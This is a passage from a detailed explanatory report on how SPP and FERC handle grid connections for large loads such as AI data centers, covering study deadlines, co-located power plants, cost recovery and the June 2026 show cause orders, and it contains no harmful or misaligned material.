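SPP suggested that requests fell after 2022 partly because it could not study and connect customers fast enough. That is possible, but the collapse in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 may also have contributed, because miners were among the applicants. The falling share of requests with signed agreements is also hard to interpret, because the newest requests had the least time to reach one.

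SPP's tariff caused some of the delay. A utility that wanted to add a large load had to show that it already had enough generation to serve it, so a plan to build a power plant for a new data center did not count. In June 2025, SPP proposed counting planned plants, and FERC agreed that October, according to CES's *Large Load Interconnection in SPP*. But those plants still had to get through SPP's generator queue. White & Case's *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process* (2026) reports that the queue took three to six years and that developers abandoned about 70% of the projects.

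SPP also warned FERC that large loads might go to other regions or countries. It advertised its own region as "an attractive destination for major power users".

SPP's working groups began discussing the plan in late May 2025. A committee of SPP's members first voted it down (Konidena, *SPP's Large Load Integration Path*, 2025), but approved a revised version on August 21. The revision postponed the conditional service and dropped a route for power plants farther from the data center (LexBlog, *SPP Proposes to Speed Up Interconnection Process for High Impact Large Loads*, 2025). The Board approved the revised plan on September 4.

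SPP filed the plan with FERC on October 24, the day after Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked for a national rule in a letter. SPP's Board had approved the plan seven weeks earlier, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

### Who qualifies, and what SPP studies

The rules apply to any new commercial or industrial site that SPP classes as a "High Impact Large Load". The threshold is 50 megawatts for sites on lines above 69 kilovolts and 10 megawatts for sites on lines of 69 kilovolts or less, which carry less power. SPP took the higher figure from an industry survey and added the lower one because 69-kilovolt lines are common in the eastern part of its grid. Existing sites are exempt unless they expand by at least the threshold amount.

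The data center's utility, rather than the data center, applies for the fast track, so SPP is not involved in the retail relationship between the two, which states regulate. A group of SPP's transmission owners told FERC that the plan set no terms for retail sales.

SPP already studied new loads, but now adds a more demanding study that it aims to finish within 90 days. Engineers check whether lines would overload, how much current would flow in a short circuit, and whether the grid would stabilize after a sudden disturbance at the site. If they find a weakness, they run a more detailed simulation of events that last a fraction of a second. If SPP cannot meet the 90-day limit, it only has to explain why and estimate how much longer it needs.

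The utility pays a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs the detailed simulation. The local transmission owner can require its own study, with a $25,000 deposit. SPP and the transmission owner refund whatever they do not spend.

FERC agreed with SPP that these deposits would discourage speculative requests, but they probably will not discourage many. A developer seeking the fastest connection could apply in three places for less than the price of a small house, if the local utilities cooperated.

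### What a large load must do once it is connected

SPP also set operating rules, because a large data center can disturb the grid even when there is enough power to supply it.

SPP schedules power plants according to its forecast of demand, which normally depends on the weather, the season and the time of day. A data center that starts training an AI model at 2 a.m. does not fit that pattern. Large loads must supply an hourly forecast and, every five minutes, a forecast for the next 15 minutes. A 400-megawatt data center must also update its forecast for the following two hours if its expected use moves more than 40 megawatts from the hourly forecast.

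Even a correct forecast is not enough if demand changes faster than power plants can respond. Unless SPP instructs otherwise, large loads may not raise or lower their demand by more than 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a 400-megawatt data center takes 20 minutes to reach full power. An AI data center's power use can jump much faster, so its owner may need batteries or software to smooth out the changes.

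Large loads must also send SPP live data on their power use. SPP's ordinary monitoring system takes a reading every four seconds, which is too slow to catch the fastest swings. The transmission owner therefore installs a phasor measurement unit, a device that takes rapid readings synchronized with others across the grid, and the customer pays for it. Engineers can use the readings to identify which site is causing an oscillation before it spreads.

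The transmission operator must be able to disconnect the load remotely if the grid is in serious trouble. Otherwise, it might have to cut off whole neighborhoods to reduce demand by the same amount. A separate rule forbids taking power from the grid without suitable transmission service, as happened at Susquehanna in 2023.

A data center can also cause trouble by disconnecting itself from the grid. Some switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, according to a report by the standards body NERC. This protects the computers, but if several large sites do it at once, the grid suddenly has far too much generation. PJM had a scare of this kind in July 2026. SPP requires large loads to "ride through" brief disturbances, or stay connected during them. It said in June that it had learned from large power losses in Texas and Spain when developing its procedures.

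SPP's market monitor supported the plan but saw two gaps. Large loads had no financial incentive to forecast accurately, and the rules exempted existing sites that could cause the same problems as new ones. Both criticisms are reasonable. A 200-megawatt data center that opened in 2024 can disturb the grid as much as one that opens in 2027.

### Why the power plant has to be close

The second process is for power plants that serve a particular large load. The plant must connect within two substations of the load. On a 765-kilovolt line, the limit is one substation because those lines cover long distances. One plant can serve several loads if the whole arrangement involves no more than five substations.

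When a power plant is next to the data center it serves, most of its output travels only a short distance and has little effect on the rest of the grid. Commissioner David Rosner wrote in a concurrence that the effects of the plant and the load "effectively cancel each other out". If the plant is on the other side of Oklahoma, its output changes the flows on lines across the region, and engineers have to check all of them.

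The plant and the data center offset each other only while the plant's output matches the data center's demand. SPP therefore limits the plant to the data center's forecast use in each hour, except in emergencies or where the plant's agreement allows more. If the data center expects to use 300 megawatts, a 400-megawatt plant can offer only 300. Rosner called this limited connection the "secret sauce" of the proposal.

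The limit depends on a forecast from the customer's side. An inflated forecast would let the plant sell the extra power to the wider grid, which makes the market monitor's concern about accuracy more serious. SPP could at least compare the forecast with live data from the site.

Because SPP has to study only the plant's local effects, it expects to finish the study in 90 days and the whole process, including the connection agreement, in 150. Its standard generator process was supposed to take 12 months but had taken much longer. Developers can apply at any time, and SPP studies each request separately.

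To show that it is serious, the plant's developer must also pay a $20,000 fee and a study deposit of $250,000 or $500,000, depending on the plant's size, and post security of $8,000 per megawatt. It must control the site and have reached a milestone such as a fuel contract or an application for a land use permit. The plant must open within five years. These requirements are much more likely to deter speculation than the deposits for the data center.

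SPP told FERC that the fast track would not harm other power plant developers, because outside consultants would do most of the new studies and SPP would leave the new plants out of studies already under way. This protects developers already in the queue more than those who apply later. SPP eventually adds the new plants to its grid models, and those plants may use up capacity on nearby lines.

The limited connection expires five years after the plant opens. To stay connected, the plant has to go through SPP's standard process.

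### Conditional service for up to seven years

Neither of the two January processes gives the data center transmission service. Its utility has to request that separately, and firm service may require new lines or a power plant that is not finished. Under the conditional service that FERC approved in June, a large load can operate for up to seven years on whatever transmission capacity is available while its utility arranges firm service.

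In return, SPP can cut the load's power when lines are full or the grid is in an emergency. The service has lower priority than all firm service and the same priority as monthly non-firm service, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*. It resembles the interim service that FERC ordered for co-located data centers in PJM, but the load does not have to be at a power plant.

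The service also gives developers a reason to bring their own generation. Natasha Henderson, a senior director at SPP, said that a power plant at the same site as the load makes SPP less likely to need to turn the load off.

Large loads choose whether to accept these interruptions, unlike the compulsory cuts in PJM's later curtailment plan.

### A 400-megawatt data center in Oklahoma

Suppose a developer wants to build a 400-megawatt data center on a 345-kilovolt line in Oklahoma, with a 400-megawatt gas plant one substation away. The data center takes two years to build and the plant takes four. The study times below come from SPP's filing and assume complete applications and no delays.

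| Time since application | Data center | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Utility pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit | Developer pays $270,000 in fees and deposits and provides $3.2 million in security |
| 3 months | SPP completes its study | SPP is still studying the plant |
| 5 months | Construction can go ahead | Developer has a connection agreement |
| Year 2 | Opens on conditional service | Under construction |
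| Year 4 | Can rely mostly on the plant | Opens with a limited connection |
| Year 9 | Conditional service ends | Limited connection ends |

The data center faces the most risk between years two and four, when it depends on spare capacity on the grid. On a hot August afternoon, SPP could order it to stop taking power, and it would have to shut down or use its backup generators. Without the conditional service, it might have to wait two more years for the plant, and longer if firm service required a new line.

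From year four, the data center's power supply is much more secure but still not guaranteed. If the plant breaks down, the data center can draw 400 megawatts from the grid only if the grid has spare capacity.

Both temporary arrangements run out in year nine, and the developer has to prepare for this early. The plant needs an ordinary connection before it can get network service. In March 2026, FERC approved a new standard process for SPP that combines generator studies with transmission planning and charges plants a flat fee per megawatt. White & Case reports that the process should produce an agreement in less than a year. If the upgrades then took five years, the longest construction time in American Transmission Company's estimate, the developer would have to apply by year three, before the plant opened.

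The fast track therefore saves the developer time at the start and leaves much of the ordinary work for later. This is still worthwhile for a company that wants its computers running in the second year.

### Few objections, and no dissent

FERC took 82 days to decide on the first two processes. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) set only one condition, that SPP correct some drafting errors, such as wrong acronyms. Nobody dissented, and most commenters supported the plan.

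Enchanted Rock, a company that supplies on-site generators, made the main request for a change. SPP caps the size of a plant in the fast process at 125% of the load it serves, or more if the required reserve margin is above 15%. Enchanted Rock asked for 150%, arguing that data center operators often want power at least 99.9% of the time and need extra generators in case some fail.

SPP replied that the cap limited how much capacity could use the fast process, not how many spare generators an owner could install. Enchanted Rock was satisfied and withdrew its request, and FERC found the cap reasonable in any case.

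Eolian, the developer that proposed a 60-to-90-day study in the national proceeding, wanted to be sure that plants outside the fast process could still serve large loads, and SPP confirmed that they could. The solar trade group SEIA asked for regular reports on how well the new processes worked, but FERC declined to require them.

SPP had an easier legal task than PJM did over Susquehanna because it was proposing rules for its whole region instead of special terms for one plant. FERC gives grid operators more freedom than utilities to adapt its standard procedures for connecting power plants, because grid operators are less likely to favor particular companies.

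### A model for other regions

Rosner urged other regions to consider similar proposals. He said SPP's plan advanced three of Wright's goals: it paired new loads with new generation, limited costs for other customers, and came from the grid operator without an order from FERC. He also compared the plan to FERC's new services for co-located data centers in PJM, because both take advantage of the short distance between a plant and its customer.

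FERC praised SPP again on June 18. In its fact sheet on the show cause orders, FERC wrote that SPP "stands out" for its two January processes, according to *FERC's Bold Move on Large Loads* by 1point5c. The law firm Baker Botts also cites the processes as an example of the progress FERC recognized when it chose separate regional proceedings over a single national rule.

FERC was praising the program's design, since it had few results to judge. SPP's June 9 article promoting the program included no figures for how many data centers had applied or connected. The 90-day and 150-day study times were still targets, and the conditional service was not due to start until July.

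SPP had also not settled who would pay for the transmission lines that large loads need. Its state regulators were discussing how to divide those costs while affecting other customers as little as possible, and SPP expected recommendations in November. Rosner's statement that the plan would protect other customers from rising bills was therefore premature, though pairing loads with nearby plants should reduce the number of new lines. FERC sent show cause orders to SPP and the other five grid operators.

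## The six orders of June 18, 2026

In the six orders, FERC made preliminary findings that each tariff appeared unlawful on the evidence so far. No tariff changed on June 18, because the existing rules stay in force until FERC imposes a replacement or accepts one the operator proposes.

All five commissioners supported the orders, and each wrote a separate statement. According to the FERC staff presentation *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, the orders affect 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia. The six regions account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity use under FERC-regulated rates.

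The operators and their transmission owners had 60 days to respond, but they could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare their own changes under section 205. In PJM's case, FERC set the earliest refund date the law allows, so it could later order refunds going back almost to the start of the case.

FERC also told the operators to protect deals already under way, as utilities, data center companies and NRG had asked. Any new rules must leave reasonable time to finish agreements that are nearly complete.

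The orders cover five areas of reform: studies of large loads, protection against cost shifting, co-location, services for flexible loads, and power plants near large loads. The details below come from the order to PJM, except those on co-location, which FERC was handling in a separate PJM case.

### A study deadline of 60 to 90 days

PJM's tariff does not define a large load or explain how PJM and the utilities should study one. FERC suggested defining it as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Co-located data centers would not count. PJM could propose a different definition to suit its grid. The 20-megawatt threshold given in some accounts was Energy Secretary Chris Wright's figure.

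FERC wanted utilities to be able to apply on a data center's behalf at any time, for a nonrefundable fee. To stay in the process, utilities would have to meet tougher conditions at each stage, such as project milestones or financial commitments. They would also have to tell PJM about similar requests for the same customer, so that PJM could avoid counting the same data center several times. Commissioner David Rosner wrote that current rules encourage developers to "shop around", which wastes engineers' time and inflates forecasts.

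The study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. The utility would then receive a list of the equipment the data center needs, with nonbinding estimates of the cost and construction time. Compared with American Transmission Company's timetable, a 90-day limit could save from three months to more than a year, but it would not shorten construction.

FERC tried to reduce construction by requiring every study to consider technologies that let existing lines carry more power. Advanced conductors, for example, can carry more current on the same towers. Dynamic line ratings let an operator send more power through a line when cool or windy weather keeps it from overheating. A utility that preferred conventional upgrades would have to show that these technologies would not work, or would be no cheaper or faster.

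Commissioner Judy Chang cited a project in San Jose, California, where Pacific Gas and Electric installed devices that redirect power flows, allowing the utility to deliver another 100 megawatts over existing lines. That is enough for two data centers at FERC's threshold but only a tenth of what a 1,000-megawatt campus would need. Two groups that promote these technologies told FERC that installing them often takes one to three years. FERC did not require anyone to use them.

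The operating rules that FERC found missing, such as hourly forecasts and remote disconnection, closely resemble SPP's. FERC wanted PJM to put them in a standard service agreement so that it could enforce them.

Transmission owners do much of the study work in PJM, and FERC did not try to change that. The order names more than 40 of them. A developer would therefore benefit from the deadline only if its local transmission owner met it.

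### When a data center uses less power than planned

PJM's website lists local transmission projects and their costs, but it does not identify which ones utilities are building for large loads. FERC wanted a searchable list showing how much large load each zone expects, which upgrades each request needs, and the cost of those upgrades. At a meeting in February 2026, Iowa's top utility regulator had explained that states cannot charge a transmission cost to the customer responsible if they cannot see why it arose.

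The list would cover only the upgrades that transmission owners plan for their own zones. FERC left out regional lines because stricter planning rules already apply to them.

FERC also found that PJM needed a standard cost recovery agreement, to be signed by PJM, the transmission owner and the eligible customer (usually the data center's utility). If the eligible customer used less transmission service than it had requested because the data center was smaller than planned or never opened, it would still owe a minimum payment. The eligible customer would also have to provide financial security, and the transmission owner would credit any payments against its own revenue requirement.

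Suppose the rate in a zone is $100,000 per megawatt, as in the earlier examples. A utility requests 500 megawatts for a data center that needs upgrades costing $80 million a year, but the data center never opens. Without an agreement, existing customers pay the full $80 million. If the utility has guaranteed payment for all 500 megawatts at the old rate, it owes $50 million and existing customers pay the other $30 million. If the upgrades cost $30 million a year, the guarantee more than covers them.

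FERC wanted the minimum payment to be "commensurate with the costs incurred", but it also suggested basing it on the megawatts requested. As the example shows, the two methods can produce very different amounts. Chang repeated her objection to guarantees "untethered" from the cost of serving a particular data center. FERC asked for other ideas and for advice on how large the minimum payment should be.

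Consumer advocates from five states said the order failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They had a point, because FERC wrote that it did not intend to question existing methods of dividing those costs. Even a data center that opens on time and uses all its power could therefore raise other customers' bills. In the example with $80 million of upgrades, those customers would pay $28.5 million more a year.

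Commissioner Lindsay See defended spreading most upgrade costs through the shared rate, but only if utilities use new technology to keep those costs reasonable. She was also open to charging large loads directly "in appropriate cases".

Another limitation is that the guarantee comes from the utility, not the data center. If the project fails, the utility has to pay and could pass the cost on to the households and businesses it serves, unless a state tariff or a contract makes the developer responsible. The agreement therefore protects neighboring utilities better than the utility's own customers. If one company both owns the lines and serves the data center, it would be on both sides of the agreement.

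Some data centers already give guarantees directly to transmission owners, as Aligned did to ComEd. FERC found that these contracts affect transmission rates and that the companies should file them. It asked whether such a contract could replace the utility's guarantee if it protected other customers at least as well.

### Co-location and flexible data centers

Outside PJM, FERC asked each operator whether its tariff was clear enough about data centers located at power plants and about customers with their own generators. FERC's earlier decision on PJM's rules suggests that the commission would accept a tariff that makes clear how a plant's owner can serve a data center and requires someone to take transmission service on the data center's behalf.

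FERC also wanted PJM to offer its three new co-location services (interim non-firm service, firm contract demand and non-firm contract demand) to flexible data centers elsewhere on the grid. FERC found that the existing services did not suit customers that were willing and able to limit their use.

For example, a 300-megawatt data center might connect to a line that has room for only 200 megawatts at the summer peak. With interim service, it could open before the utility strengthened the line, but it would have to reduce its use whenever PJM told it to. If it instead had a permanent contract for 200 megawatts of firm service, the utility might not need to strengthen the line. The data center would have to get the other 100 megawatts from batteries or generators, or do less computing. In either case, it would need equipment to keep its draw from the grid within the limit.

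Chang was more cautious about this change than her colleagues. She wrote that the new services would mean running the grid "tighter" and relying more on batteries, backup generators and control systems. FERC's experience in PJM had shown how complicated the services were, and she wanted evidence on how they might affect other regions. Her caution is reasonable, since PJM may not offer the first of these services until 2029.

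### Power plants close to the data centers they serve

FERC found that PJM had no study process or service for a power plant that produces only what a nearby data center uses, which could lead to unnecessary delays and upgrades. It suggested three solutions, and PJM could adopt more than one or propose its own.

One is a temporary connection like SPP's, with the plant's output matched to the data center's hourly forecast.

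Another would use an existing plant's connection. Suppose a 400-megawatt plant has the right to send 400 megawatts to the grid. A developer adds a new 300-megawatt plant and a 300-megawatt data center behind the same connection. If the data center shuts down, the two plants could send out 700 megawatts, so protective equipment has to limit them to 400. PJM has already studied whether the grid can carry 400 megawatts, so it would have less new work to do.

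The third would allow a new plant and a new data center to share a new connection, with equipment that prevents the plant from sending any power to the grid. This arrangement could be permanent, because the plant would never add to the flows on PJM's lines.

FERC left open whether plants with limited connections could sell electricity in PJM's market or count as capacity. Revenue from those sales could help developers pay for the plants. PJM is short of capacity but might not be able to rely on a plant that can serve only one customer.

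### The orders to PJM and SPP

Only PJM's order left out most co-location issues, because FERC was dealing with them in the separate case it decided in part the same day. SPP was further ahead on studies and nearby power plants. FERC used SPP's processes as examples for the other regions but told PJM it did not have to copy them.

SPP still received an order. Its most obvious gap was probably in cost protection, because it had not settled who would pay for the transmission lines that large loads need.

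MISO, CAISO, ISO-NE and NYISO had not made comparable progress since October 2025, although FERC acknowledged their continuing work. They could not all adopt the same solution. CAISO, for example, does not offer the traditional transmission services that came out of Order No. 888, according to FERC's fact sheet, so it cannot simply add PJM's new services to them. The operators also divide planning work with their transmission owners in different ways.

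### The authority FERC claimed

FERC based its authority on the transmission service that a data center's utility needs. It avoided saying that it could regulate every large load's connection to the grid.

Before a utility can get that service, engineers have to study whether the grid can provide it and which upgrades it would require. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. FERC concluded that it has exclusive authority to make sure the study process is fair, because the process "directly affects" those rates.

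Wright had made a similar argument about wholesale power prices, but the connection between a study and a transmission rate is much more direct. If engineers decide that a line needs a thicker wire, the cost of the wire goes into the rate.

FERC also claimed authority over studies for large customers that buy transmission separately from power, where state law or the utility allows it. The Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. FERC* supports this claim.

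The claim is easier to challenge when a data center buys power and delivery together from its local utility, an arrangement called bundled service. FERC's wording covers large loads that a utility includes in its growth forecast, so it applies to many of these customers. A state could object that FERC is in effect regulating a retail customer's connection. FERC could answer that it is regulating only the utility's use of the interstate grid. That answer is a better argument than Wright's, but the Court left FERC's authority over bundled service unsettled.

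FERC wrote that states would continue to set the terms of retail sales, decide which companies may make them, and control where data centers go. States also choose their mix of power plants and decide how to divide transmission costs among retail customers. FERC said it "need not comprehensively address" its authority over other aspects of adding large loads.

Chang hoped that this restraint would reassure the states. But Commissioner David LaCerte told PJM that if its response was inadequate, he was ready to play "jurisdictional hardball" and FERC would write the rules itself.

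### Comparison with Wright's proposal

| Issue | Wright's proposal, October 2025 | FERC's order to PJM, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A national rule | One of six regional cases |
| Regions without a grid operator | Covered | Not covered |
| Size of load | More than 20 MW | 50 MW or more, above 69 kV (suggested) |
| What FERC would regulate | The large load's connection to the transmission system | The study and terms of transmission service for the large load |
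| Study time | Possibly 60 days for flexible loads and some co-located sites | 60 to 90 days for all large loads |
| Network upgrades | Large load pays 100%, possibly with credits later | Shared rate, with a minimum payment guaranteed by the utility |
| Nearby power plants | Study plants and loads together | Special studies or services for plants with limited output |
| Regional supply of generation | A question about existing plants that switch to serving a data center | A report from PJM within 30 days |
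| Retail sales | Left to states | Left to states |

FERC adopted many of Wright's practical ideas, including faster studies, deterrents to speculative requests and better treatment of flexible loads. It went further than he had on study times, because its deadline would apply even to data centers that wanted firm service.

FERC departed from him most on who pays. It kept the shared rate instead of charging data centers the full cost of their upgrades, and focused on what happens if a data center uses less service than planned. This should please utilities that wanted to earn a return on new lines, but it gives households less protection when a successful data center needs expensive upgrades.

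Chairman Laura Swett presented the orders as delivering what Wright had asked for. The orders did pursue his goals, but FERC had not adopted his legal theory or his rule on costs. FERC's staff said the docket for his proposal would stay open for possible further action.

### Six cases instead of one rule

The two main reasons Swett gave for proceeding region by region were speed and regional differences. For a national rule, FERC would have had to publish a draft, take comments, issue a final version and consider requests to change it. Every utility would then have had to file a revised tariff, often more than once.

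Swett pointed to Order No. 2023, the latest revision of the procedure for connecting power plants. It began with an advance notice in July 2021, and some of the resulting tariff changes were still unfinished in June 2026. Order No. 2222, which opened power markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries, took even longer. FERC proposed it in November 2016, and the last round of filings ended around May 2026, though some operators had not yet implemented all the changes. She did not predict that a large-load rule would take as long.

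Section 206 cases can also be slow, as the PJM co-location case shows. But the June orders produced proposals from grid operators within five months. In an ordinary rulemaking, FERC might still have been collecting comments on a draft by then.

The regional approach also let operators write rules that fit their own grids and file them under section 205. LaCerte called that section's more lenient standard one of the "significant perks" of filing voluntarily. But FERC may have to accept a weak proposal from one region even if another has found a better solution. A company that builds data centers across the country would also still face different deadlines, deposits and operating rules, which was the Data Center Coalition's original complaint.

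The six orders are probably safer in court than the rule Wright proposed, mainly because FERC claimed less authority rather than because it split the matter into separate cases. Swett cited Supreme Court precedent that agencies can generally choose between making rules and deciding individual cases. If a court rejected one order because of a fact about that region, the other five could survive, but a ruling against the argument that studies directly affect transmission rates would put all six at risk.

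FERC needs stronger evidence before it can make final findings. In the PJM order, it relied mostly on comments about Wright's national proposal. Some commenters gave evidence of problems in PJM, such as Buckeye's figures on transmission spending, but many made arguments that could apply anywhere. That may be enough to open a case, but to replace a tariff under section 206, FERC has to prove that the particular tariff is unlawful.

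Chang urged people in every region to take part for this reason. She also said a disadvantage of individual cases was that FERC's rules against private discussions with the parties now applied, so the commissioners could no longer talk informally about these issues with state regulators or others in the six regions. To help the public participate, FERC's Office of Public Participation published a guide, *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*.

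The biggest omission is the area outside the six regions, which includes much of the Southeast and accounts for more than a third of the electricity use under FERC-regulated rates. Swett acknowledged that utilities there face the same problems and encouraged them to file their own changes. Georgia's commission and Duke Energy had asked FERC to exempt such areas, so they largely got what they wanted, at least for now.

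### The reports on generation

All six operators had 30 days to describe how they planned to secure enough generation, including dates for votes and filings. In its report, PJM (2026) relied largely on its backstop purchase and its curtailment plan. FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan in October, as Howland reported.

The Energy Department also addressed who would pay for new generation in an early October filing at FERC, which *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called rare. The department wanted a way to track whether each project opens, shrinks, falls behind schedule or disappears, so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them. The June order's cost recovery agreement does not do this, because it covers only transmission.

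### PJM gets three more months

On July 28, PJM and most of its large transmission owners asked for a 90-day pause. Another transmission owner, Silver Run Electric, followed on August 3. PJM said it needed time to consider the June order together with the co-location case and to consult its members. It planned an advisory vote for October 28.

The transmission owners had to prepare their own filings because they have the exclusive right to propose certain rates in PJM. They were working on the standard cost recovery agreement, prices for the new services, and penalties for customers that exceed their limits. A data center would need both sets of filings to know how it could connect and what it would pay.

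Constellation, the Corporate Energy Buyers Association and a group of industrial customers supported the pause. FERC (2026) granted it on August 14, three days before the original deadline, and moved the deadline to November 16. FERC had warned in June that it would not grant such requests "reflexively" and would look unfavorably on any extension beyond 90 days.

By then, some parties had also asked FERC to clarify or reconsider the June order. PJM told FERC that it would take their cost concerns into account in its own proposal.

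### The November filings

Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counted five operators with tariff changes by November 19. According to Howland, PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

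PJM's proposal would be a big change. As recently as September 29, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) said that PJM had no queue for connecting loads. PJM learned about new data centers from the companies that supply electricity to customers. Twelve utilities presented their latest forecasts that day.

A joint review could avoid separate upgrades for plants and data centers that are close together, as Wright had suggested. It could also help PJM see more clearly whether enough plants were on the way to serve the new demand.

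But a one-year review is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested. It could still be faster for a data center whose utility now takes 18 months, or for a power plant that would otherwise spend years in the queue, though it would be slower for a data center whose local utility could finish its studies in six months. PJM will have to show that the benefits of studying everything together justify the wait.

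John Miller, the Corporate Energy Buyers Association's director of transmission policy, thought the proposal would slow both new generation and customers' connections. In an opinion article, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, he called it a "mega queue" that would "inject chaos" (Miller, 2026). His association represents companies that buy large amounts of electricity, so it has an interest in quick connections. Still, it had supported giving PJM extra time to write the proposal, and PJM's history with power plants gives customers reason to worry about a shared queue.

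Separately, NERC and PJM each sent FERC reliability proposals for large computing loads in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). In June, Rosner had called it essential for NERC to finish the first phase of its work on these loads by the end of the year. NERC's standards can also apply outside the six regions, so they could fill part of the gap that the show cause orders left.

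PJM had told FERC that it would file under section 205. On the usual 60-day schedule, FERC would rule on PJM's proposal around the middle of January 2027, though it can ask for more information first. Courts generally wait for a final decision before reviewing a case like this, so a challenge to the preliminary findings would probably be premature.

FERC may never make its findings final. It decided in August that PJM and any transmission owners that filed their own tariff changes by November 16 would no longer have to defend the old tariff, and that the show cause case would stay on hold. If FERC accepts their proposals, it could close the case without deciding whether the old tariff was unlawful.
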